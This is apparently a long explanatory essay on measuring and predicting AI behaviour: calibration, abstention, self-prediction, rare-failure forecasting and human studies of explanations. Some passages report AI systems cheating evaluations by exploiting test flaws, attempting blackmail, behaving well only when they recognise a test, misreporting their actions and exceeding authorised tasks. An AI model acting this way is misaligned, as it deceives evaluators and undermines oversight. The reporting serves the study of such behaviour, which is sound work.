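*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to state their confidence as a number. GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence between 90 and 100 on almost all its answers, with an average of about 98, but was right about 82% of the time. A user learns little from a rating that high because nearly every answer gets one. Claude Fable 5 varied its confidence more. It was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

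More capable models may have more accurate confidence. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the larger model within a generation did better, and GPT-5 did worse at its low reasoning setting than at higher ones. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the comparison, did worst of all.

Longer tasks expose larger errors. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 software tasks to three agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps using tools. A second copy of each model then reviewed the finished code and estimated the chance that it worked:

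| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The models' estimates were slightly better at separating successes from failures before any work began than after the models saw the finished code, though with 100 tasks this difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewing model. When they told it to look for bugs, its estimates were lower and better calibrated.

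For GPT-5.2 Codex, a standard statistical rescaling of the original estimates worked much better still, reducing the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling keeps the estimates in the same order, so it could not improve the AUROC of 0.58. An engineer with the rescaled estimates would know that about a third of the code works, but would have little idea which parts.

A model can also overestimate its chances of success but still predict which problems it is more likely to solve. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in a branch of geometry, each of which it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because they were already solved or badly stated. On the other 87, the model's average estimate was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). Its estimates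 still had an AUROC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could ignore the percentages and still use the ranking to decide which problems to try first.

There were only nine successes, and some of the problems had similar proofs. The design also exaggerates the model's overconfidence, because choosing problems with high estimates favors those the model overestimated.

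Overconfidence can lead a model to accept jobs it will fail. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine coding jobs in a row, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models could do half the jobs, so accepting every job earned nothing on average. Their choices made sense given their estimates of how likely they were to succeed, but those estimates were too high. After a few failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half the jobs and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. Sonnet had become more cautious about jobs in general but no better at telling which ones it could do.

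### Declining to answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 datasets to test whether models decline to answer when they should. Some questions omit a necessary detail, as when a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but does not mention the dog's weight. A good answer would ask for it. Other questions rest on false premises, have no known answer or depend on recent events. Among models from 2024 and early 2025, larger ones were hardly better at declining, and training models to reason reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning models often invented the missing detail and gave a definite answer, even when their chain of thought expressed doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to tell the user.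 Some of these models' failures therefore come from not reporting a problem they have already detected, and better knowledge would not fix that.

Recent models decline much more often on questions of fact. The company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that adds a point for each right answer, deducts one for each wrong answer and gives zero for declining. On an earlier edition, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 got 57% right with a net score of 20, which means it got about 37% wrong and seldom declined. The October 2026 edition has harder questions, so the scores are not directly comparable. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score. The published figures imply roughly these results, and the last column applies the 9-point penalty from the 90% threshold:

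| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Net score, 1-point penalty | Net score, 9-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 36% | 54 | about 15 |

Fable is the better choice for someone who can easily check each answer; otherwise, Carbon is better. Neither model's instructions mentioned a 9-point penalty, and Fable might decline to answer more often if they did.

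Declining also has a drawback. Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it did not get right, but its net score was outside the top three, so it must have got fewer than half the questions right. In *Know2Guess* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered. A model that admits it does not know a fact may still fail to notice when a question leaves out information it needs, such as a dog's weight.

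### DARPA's programme on machine competence

In 2019 DARPA began a separate programme, Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), on systems that report how conditions affect their performance. The announcement, *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), gives the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night, each of which reports its accuracy in such conditions and how much experience supports that figure. One reports that it can distinguish people from objects with 90% accuracy, and that it has done so more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99% accuracy from fewer than 100 attempts.

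*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes one such system, built by the defence company BAE Systems. It monitored a neural network that estimated the distance to obstacles for a simulated car. The developers generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them. They then recorded its errors and its "strategies" (groups of similar patterns of internal activity). A statistical method used these records to sort the images into conditions associated with good or bad performance, and other models predicted the network's performance from those conditions. The system could warn, for example, that darkness might cause errors in the estimated distance to an embankment, and suggest a different action.

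DARPA required its contractors to measure how good such warnings were. BAE reported that its system identified more than 95% of the conditions that affected performance and correctly predicted the network's strategy 90% of the time. Its predictions of performance scored 99% when it could use its full, complicated description, but 80% when it had to summarise the conditions in a few combinations that a person could take in. Explanations of single decisions were also less accurate when they were simple enough for a person to follow.

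These are the company's own figures, from a simulator in which programmers had set the conditions. Checking a claim to have found 95% of the relevant conditions requires a complete list of them, and nobody has one for a real road. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) adds that a machine mostly assesses itself on data from its own version of the task, and that version may be wrong. DARPA now lists the programme as complete.

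### Finding and publishing groups of errors

BAE's sorting of images is one way to search test results for groups of inputs with unusually high error. If the data come in named columns, a program can try combinations of their values, such as self-employed applicants under 30. Images and text have no such columns, so the program instead groups inputs that a network represents with similar numbers. A person then looks at the groups with the most errors and tries to name what their members share.

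Average figures can hide such groups completely. Suppose the bank's model makes 1,000 predictions, each with 90% confidence. Its predictions are correct for 95% of the 900 employees and 45% of the 100 self-employed applicants. The model is perfectly calibrated overall because 90% of its predictions are correct, but it is less accurate than a coin flip for the self-employed.

A search can also flag groups on which the model is no worse than average. If a model's true error rate is 5% for everyone and a program checks 1,000 groups of 50 people, chance alone will give about 12 of the groups an error rate of 14% or more. A tester therefore has to check each suspicious group on new cases. The bank also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. To count wrongful refusals, it would have to lend to some applicants whom the model rejects and wait to see whether they repay.

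Developers publish some of what they find in model cards and system cards. A model card is a short document that describes a model's intended uses, the data its developer tested it on and the results, ideally with separate figures for different groups and conditions. A system card usually covers a whole AI product, including its safeguards and the results of safety tests. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI disclosed that the model's chain of thought had become harder to monitor. This is useful to someone supervising Astra, but a user cannot learn from it which of her questions Astra will get wrong.

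The developer chooses the tests and writes the card, so a weakness may be missing because nobody looked for it or nobody wanted to publish it. Published figures can also change. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI altered several results in its Astra blog post after publishing it. Anyone who relies on such figures should record which version they came from and prefer figures that an outsider has reproduced.

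### Known weaknesses and unknown ones

A list of known weaknesses can predict errors in new conditions when only the mix of cases changes. Suppose the bank has published error rates of 2% for employees and 20% for the self-employed. When 10% of its applicants are self-employed, its overall error rate is 3.8%. If their share rises to 40%, anyone with the list can work out that the overall rate will rise to 9.2%.

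The list fails when the groups change. In a recession, builders who would once have repaid may lose their work, so the 20% figure no longer describes them. Even in stable conditions, tests can miss rare cases. If one applicant in 10,000 has some feature that causes the model to make errors, a test on 1,000 applicants has a 90% chance of including none of them. Forecasts of behaviour based on test results have the same problem.

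Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a model's ability to predict its own failures carries over to unfamiliar tasks. They trained a model only on trivia questions to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. On new trivia, its predictions were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. On arithmetic, they separated right answers from wrong ones even better, with an AUROC of 0.93. But on a task of supplying the last word of a passage, the AUROC was only 0.61, and the model predicted a low chance of success for nearly every passage.

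Training on more kinds of task made the model better at ranking unfamiliar problems by its chances of solving them. On school mathematics problems, which the researchers left out of the training both times, the AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.75. However, the model went from mostly underestimating its chances to overestimating them, so correcting for the earlier underestimates would have made the new error worse.

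Another safeguard is to detect when conditions have changed. According to Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software*, the first release of BAE's software could recognise an environment that the monitored system had not been trained for. Such an alarm is useful even when nobody has listed the weakness in advance. But unfamiliar conditions do not always cause errors, and errors also occur in familiar ones, so an alarm is a reason to check the system's work, and the lack of one does not guarantee that the work is correct. The bank would still have to keep comparing its published error rates with what borrowers do, and a borrower can take years to default.

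## Attempts to predict what a system will do

The bank has to decide whether to use its model long before those defaults happen, so it needs to predict how the model will behave. This is DARPA's third requirement, and it covers several kinds of prediction. The bank might want to predict an average, such as the share of next year's decisions that will be wrong. A loan officer might want to predict a single case, such as whether the model will be right about a particular applicant. The bank's directors may care most about a rare event, such as the model approving a huge loan to an obvious fraudster.

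A good forecast of a model's average accuracy can be useless for predicting individual mistakes or rare disasters. If the model gets 80% of its decisions right and conditions stay the same, it will get about 80% right next year, but an officer cannot use that figure to identify which decisions will be wrong. A disaster that happens once in a million decisions has no visible effect on the average.

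### Predicting success on a single task

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that a benchmark score is not enough to predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, but a prediction based on that score alone would give it the same chance of solving an easy problem as a very hard one. The researchers therefore trained a second model, called an assessor, to predict from a question's demands whether the first model would answer it correctly.

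They began by writing 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 and above. Most rate how much of some ability or field of knowledge a question requires, such as logical reasoning or social science. Two rate how unusual the question is and how much material it contains. For example, a well-known puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. It might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess, since a model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck.

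A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on the scales. For each of 15 models, the researchers then trained an assessor on the ratings and on which questions that model had answered correctly. The assessor was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. For comparison, they trained two other assessors on the wording of the questions instead of the ratings. The table gives the AUROC of each assessor, where 0.5 is chance. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

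| What the assessor used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the question's demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The question's text, read by a retrained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| The question's text, reduced to an average of its words' numerical codes | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The assessor that used ratings was also well calibrated, with an average error of 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. Its accuracy dropped most for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, its AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, compared with a fall from 0.88 to 0.83 for the older GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to gaps in their data, which had too few combinations of demands and too few questions hard enough for the best models to fail. Models have improved a great deal since, so an assessor for a current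 one would need much harder questions.

An AUROC of 0.75 could help someone choose which answers to check first, but many failures would still look like successes. The assessor also predicts only whether an answer will be right, not what the mistake will be. The kind of mistake matters a lot when a model acts on someone's behalf, and the benchmarks included few tasks where a model does that.

### Asking the model about itself

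Asking the model what it will do would take less work, and its answer would be more useful than an outsider's forecast if it had information about itself that outsiders lack. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models have such information by asking them about hypothetical prompts. For example, they might ask a model what the second character of its response would be if it were given the words "Near the summits of Mount" to continue. A model that would have written "Fuji" should answer "u".

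"Looking Inward: Language Models Can Learn About Themselves by Introspection" trained Llama 3.1 70B on thousands of questions about its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o to predict the same Llama model from the same number of examples. On new kinds of task, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour more accurately (49.4%) than Llama did (36.6%). Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour hardly improved its predictions.

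In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, with no questions about GPT-4o itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it was not just repeating what it had learned about how it used to behave.

The ability was narrow. Before the special training, models predicted themselves about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Even after training, they could not predict features of long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They were also no better than another model at predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates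 its response internally and then reads off the feature, which would work only for short responses. They also acknowledge that the ability has no practical use so far, because anyone who wants to know how a model responds to a prompt can run the model on it.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) suspected that some of this advantage arises because a model is more similar to itself than to any other model. Its guesses should therefore fit its own behaviour best even without special access to that behaviour. The researchers asked 21 open models which sentence in a pair was better English, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained from a different random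 starting point.

Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned concepts. He does not think these results show any awareness of how the model processes information. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, similarly argue that a model could simulate its response without monitoring its internal states. They also re-examined studies in which models predicted labels derived from their own internal activity, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did as well. Someone who only wants a correct forecast need not care whether it came from simulation or introspection. The difference matters more when someone wants the model's reasons, because a model that can simulate its answer may still be unable to report what produced it.

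A developer would usually rather know how often a model will misbehave across many situations than the second letter of one reply. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict such rates on nine sets of tests, covering behaviour such as lying under pressure and exploiting flaws in a task. In one set, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure in each of several academic subjects. They then measured the correlation between the predicted and actual rates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

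| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about capable AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

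When asked about themselves, the models seem to have described AI assistants in general. They also estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general, given the same information. The larger models in the study, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at describing themselves, though the data could not rule out a small improvement. Training a model on its own record helped a little, but it also changed the model's behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it used to behave.

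Other models' behaviour is a good predictor of how a model will behave only where models behave alike. Models tend to do worse in the same academic subjects, and the correlation there was 0.83. It was −0.09 on one test of whether agents break the policies they were given, where models differed much more. A buyer who wants to know whether a particular agent will follow company policy therefore has to test that agent.

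*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence for privileged self-access mixed. Blandfort and Pawar suggest one reason their result differs from the earlier one. A model may be able to compute one short answer internally while replying to a question about it, but it never computes its average behaviour over hundreds of situations, so it has no average to draw on when asked.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

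Suppose the bank tests its model on 1,000 applications and it never approves an obvious fraudster. If the true rate of this error is p, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 independent tests is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

If a system makes a certain error at rate p, thechance that a bank sees no such errors in 1,000 independent test applications is (1 − p)^1000, which equals 5% when p is about 0.003. A bank that sees none can therefore rule out only rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The test cannot distinguish a rate of zero from one just under that limit, which would mean almost 3,000 such errors in a million applications. As a rule of thumb, n tests without a failure leave a possible failure rate of up to 3/n, so ruling out more than one failure per million uses would take about three million tests without a failure.

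In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A language model's responses vary, so a request that it refuses in one test might succeed once in 10,000 attempts. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability. Sampling enough responses to measure it would take a lot of computation, so in most of their experiments they instead calculated the probability that the model assigns to one specific harmful sentence.

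Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. To forecast how high these will go in a larger set, the method gives each request a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

where p is now its elicitation probability. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes. For the shape that Jones and colleagues assume, the share S of requests scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale once ψ is large enough:

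log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

For example, suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful output, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. These chances are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so a tenfold increase in requests cuts the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase cuts it by another third. The riskiest request in 10,000 would then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in a million about 1 in 15. The developer would have good reason to expect harmful outputs even if the model had refused every request in the test.

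Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. For multiple-choice questions with a power-seeking or self-preserving answer, the researchers forecast the highest probability that a model would assign to that answer under any of tens of thousands of possible instructions from developers. The average error was 5 percentage points.

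The forecasts assume that the test requests come from the same distribution as the requests in actual use. People who want dangerous information adapt their requests to whatever works, and Jones and colleagues did not test the forecasts under these conditions. The forecasts also assume that the line stays straight well beyond the data. The largest covered about a thousand times as many requests as the test, whereas a popular model receives billions. Someone must also specify the harmful behaviour in advance, so the method cannot predict a kind of failure that nobody has imagined.

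*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes a related forecast and relies on the same assumption. If F is the share of requests whose risk is at or below some threshold, the chance of meeting at least one riskier request among n new ones is

1 − Fⁿ

If one request in 10,000 is above the threshold, the chance of getting at least one such request is 1% in 100 requests and 63% in 10,000. If users send different kinds of request from those in the test, the estimated share of requests above the threshold is wrong, and so is the forecast.

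### Three time horizons for one model

Even an average can be hard to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. This is usually the length of task that a model completes half the time, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. METR defines a task's length as the time it takes people, and it used more than 100 coding tasks ranging from a few minutes to a day.

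Sol often exploited flaws in the tests or broke the rules of the task. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because few informative long tasks remained. METR does not consider any of these three estimates a robust measurement.

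Someone planning to give Sol work with no loopholes could not rely on any of these figures. For the lowest, a task counts as failed even if Sol could have solved it honestly, while the highest includes solutions that would not work elsewhere. Repeating the tests would not remove this ambiguity, because it comes from how Sol succeeded. METR still judged, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI, that Sol's abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, so the case does not show that they are entirely unpredictable. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

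### Models that recognise a test

METR also saw Sol reason about its evaluation environment. A model might behave well only because it has recognised a test, but this observation does not show that Sol did so. The blackmail experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, described earlier, is more direct evidence of this possibility, because the model attempted blackmail only after researchers had suppressed concepts such as "fake" inside the network.

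By the rule of thumb above, the 180 clean runs before the change would put the rate of blackmail at no more than about 1.7%, but the measured rate after the change was 7%. The 1.7% limit was calculated correctly but applied only to a model that could recognise the scenario as a test. The experiment shows that a clean record can depend on the model's belief that it is being tested, which may not hold outside the laboratory. It does not show that the rate in real use would be 7%, because suppressing these concepts may have had other effects and few real users would put the model in such a situation.

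The same problem affects other forecasts. Some of the larger models that Blandfort and Pawar tested almost never misbehaved when acting as agents, and the researchers could not tell whether this was the models' usual behaviour or a response to being tested. METR was fairly reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. METR says it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

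### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, which does not name them.

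The new version was better in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* says it was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. A model that gives up less easily might also be more inclined to continue past the limits of its task, though OpenAI has not said the two changes were connected. Either way, the previous version's record would have been a poor guide to the new one, which OpenAI learned only through testing.

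The case shows that testing can reveal a worrying tendency before the public is exposed to it, and that a company will sometimes act on the result. It does not show how accurate the forecast was, because OpenAI, like the bank with the applicants it refused, will not find out what would have happened if it had gone ahead. It also does not show how many bad tendencies such tests miss, which would require comparing released models' test results with their later behaviour.

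### Whether prediction needs explanation

Many useful forecasts need no explanation of the model. The best forecasts in Blandfort and Pawar's study came from other models' measured behaviour, without consulting the model being predicted. Zhou and colleagues' retrained language model gave no reasons for its predictions, but on familiar tasks it did as well as the assessor that used readable ratings. Staff at the bank that decided by postcode could likewise predict its decisions with a rule about income, even though income was not the cause.

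Reasons seem to help more when conditions change. On new benchmarks, the assessor that used ratings did better than both assessors that used only the text. This result is only suggestive, because the assessors differed in other ways and the ratings describe the question, not what happens inside the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Models answered a question and explained their answers, and a second model used each explanation to predict the first model's answer to a related question. The explanations improved these predictions for every model tested. An explanation of one actual decision may help to predict similar ones, even though models' general descriptions of their own behaviour predict it poorly.

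Explanation matters most when different causes would produce the same test results. A model that behaves well only because it has detected a test can get the same score as one that would behave well anyway, and more tests of the same kind will not distinguish them. A developer would have to find out why the model behaved well, or observe it in conditions it cannot distinguish from real use.

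## Experiments on whether explanations help people

In that last experiment, another language model read the explanations. DARPA's requirements concern human users, who may skim an explanation, misread it or simply like its tone. Whether explanations help them is a question about psychology as much as computing, and DARPA built its programme around experiments on people.

### How DARPA tested its own programme

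Gunning and Aha list four conditions under which people would do the same task:

- **With explanation**: the system explains every recommendation, decision or action.
- **Without explanation**: people use the same system with its explanations switched off.
- **Partial explanation**: the system gives only parts of its explanations, so that researchers can find out which parts matter.
- **Control**: people use a state-of-the-art system that cannot explain itself.

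Without a control condition in which people use the best opaque model, a study could find that explanations improve decisions but miss that the opaque model would improve them more. Suppose loan officers make the right decision on 70% of applications when they use an explainable model with its explanations off, 76% with them on, and 79% with the best opaque model. The explanations add 6 percentage points, but the bank would still do better with the opaque model, because that model is more accurate to begin with.

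The measures were the four from the first section: users' satisfaction with the explanations, their mental model, their task performance and their trust. Besides prediction, tests of a user's mental model could cover whether she understood single decisions and the system as a whole, and knew how to intervene. The programme's psychology team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, connected the measures through claims that experiments can test: a good explanation satisfies the user and improves her mental model, and a better mental model helps her perform the task and trust the system appropriately.

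About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked alone, for instance on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for short tasks.

The teams were originally meant to finish with one of two common test problems, chosen by the government's evaluators. The evaluators dropped this plan because they thought it more valuable to explore many approaches on many kinds of problem. Instead, they scored the design of each team's study, including its task, participants, hypothesis and analysis. This probably made the individual studies better, but nobody could then rank the methods. If one team's heat maps help people answer questions about videos and another's written summaries help them direct a simulated drone, the results don't show which kind of explanation is better.

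When the programme ended in 2021, its managers concluded that there was no universal solution. A doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board, and an AI system that could adapt in this way was still far off. The psychology team was also supposed to turn theories of explanation into a computational model and check it against the experiments. It was unable to do this, but it produced descriptive models that helped in designing the studies. The managers thought much more work was needed on measuring how effective explanations are.

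The managers were more positive about explainability's effect on accuracy. DARPA had expected explainability to reduce performance, but some teams found that it could improve performance. Training a system to produce explanations gives it additional information about what to learn. For example, a network trained to point to a bird as well as name it is less likely to learn to treat a branch as evidence of a bird. The managers did not claim that such training always improves performance.

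### Predicting a model from its explanations

The simplest test of a user's mental model is simulatability, which is whether the user can predict the model's output, but the test is easy to run badly. If someone has to predict how a model will classify a film review, an explanation that highlights "dreadful" as evidence for "negative" gives her the answer. She can also do well without understanding the model, by judging the review herself, because an accurate model will usually agree with her.

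Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to avoid both problems. In the forward test, participants studied explanations of some cases, then predicted the model's output on others without explanations. In the counterfactual test, they saw an explanation of the original input and predicted the model's output after the input was changed. The researchers also balanced the cases the model got right with those it got wrong, so that knowing the correct answer would not help participants predict the output. They scored explanations by how much participants' predictions improved over those they had made without explanations.

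One study tested five kinds of explanation on film reviews and on census records, from which the model predicted whether someone had a high income. Two kinds clearly helped people predict the model's output. LIME raised their accuracy by about 11 percentage points on the census records but barely changed it on the reviews. Explanations that compared a case with a similar known example raised accuracy by about 10 points in the counterfactual tests. Both estimates had wide margins of error. There was no clear benefit from rules that were enough to determine the model's output, step-by-step changes that reversed it, or a combination of all the methods.

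Participants also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not predict which explanations would help them. The first link in DARPA's chain therefore looks weak, at least for these methods, because an explanation can satisfy users without helping them predict the system's behavior.

Explanations in ordinary language have a similar problem. If a model's explanation for why eagles can fly is that all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested such expectations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models often failed to behave as their explanations implied, and the explanations that people found more plausible were no better at indicating what the models would do. These are old models, and the more recent experiment described earlier found that explanations did improve predictions. But in that experiment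 a language model made the predictions, and it might use an explanation differently from a person.

### Readable models and missed errors

An inherently interpretable model provides a faithful explanation of its predictions, but that explanation may still not help its users. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether seeing how such a model works helps people. In several experiments, a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. The researchers varied whether the model used two facts about each apartment or eight, and whether participants could see its weights or only its predictions.

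Participants who could see the weights of the two-fact model were better at predicting its price estimates. They did not follow those estimates more closely, however, and people who could see a model's weights were worse at correcting its large mistakes. For example, the model's estimate was much too high for an apartment with three bathrooms but only one bedroom. People who saw only the estimate were more likely to notice that something was wrong. The researchers think this is probably due to information overload, because people working through the weights have less attention left for the unusual apartment.

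This counts against Rudin's argument that readable models make errors easier to find. But when her team worked on New York's electricity grid, reading the results helped them find errors in the data. The two findings are compatible if the reader's time and expertise matter. Rudin's team were specialists working on one problem, while the participants in the pricing experiments were members of the public making a series of quick estimates. A loan officer with a queue of applications may be more like those participants.

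The experiment also shows that a person can have an accurate mental model of how a system calculates and still fail to notice when the calculation makes no sense. DARPA had hoped that people's mental models and their ability to notice such errors would improve together.

### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

Better decisions are not enough to show that explanations have produced appropriate reliance. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and must accept or reverse each one:

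| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations she accepts | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations she reverses | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Correct decisions in total | 74 | 79 |

Her accuracy rises by 5 percentage points, although she now catches fewer of the model's mistakes. The explanations have only made her agree with the model more often, which raises her accuracy because the model is usually right. If she had accepted all of the model's outputs without reading them, she would have made 80 correct decisions.

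*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations from an AI that was about as accurate as the participants, because earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the person alone and the person and AI together. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law school admission test. People working with the AI could do better than either the people or the AI alone, but explanations did not add to this improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

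*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether professionals use explanations more critically. In the study, 457 clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were right 73% of the time. Some then received predictions from a sound model, and others from one that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia based on age. The explanations were heat maps on chest X-rays.

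| Advice from the AI | Change in the clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sound predictions | +2.9 points |
| Sound predictions with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 points |
| Biased predictions with explanations | −9.1 points |

The heat maps for the biased model highlighted areas unrelated to the disease, so the clinicians had evidence that something was wrong. But the heat maps helped them by about 2 points at most, which could be chance. A faithful explanation of a bad reason is useful, as argued in the first section, but only if people recognise that the reason is bad.

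*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, usually considered a small effect. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Whether the AI gave explanations made no detectable difference to the size of the shortfall. This result is an average over very different tasks and methods, so explanations could still help in some cases and do harm in others.

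In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found one situation where explanations help. Participants solved mazes with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was hard, an explanation that was easy to check made people less likely to follow bad advice. The researchers think people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. Following a marked path to see whether it hits a wall takes much less effort than solving the whole maze.

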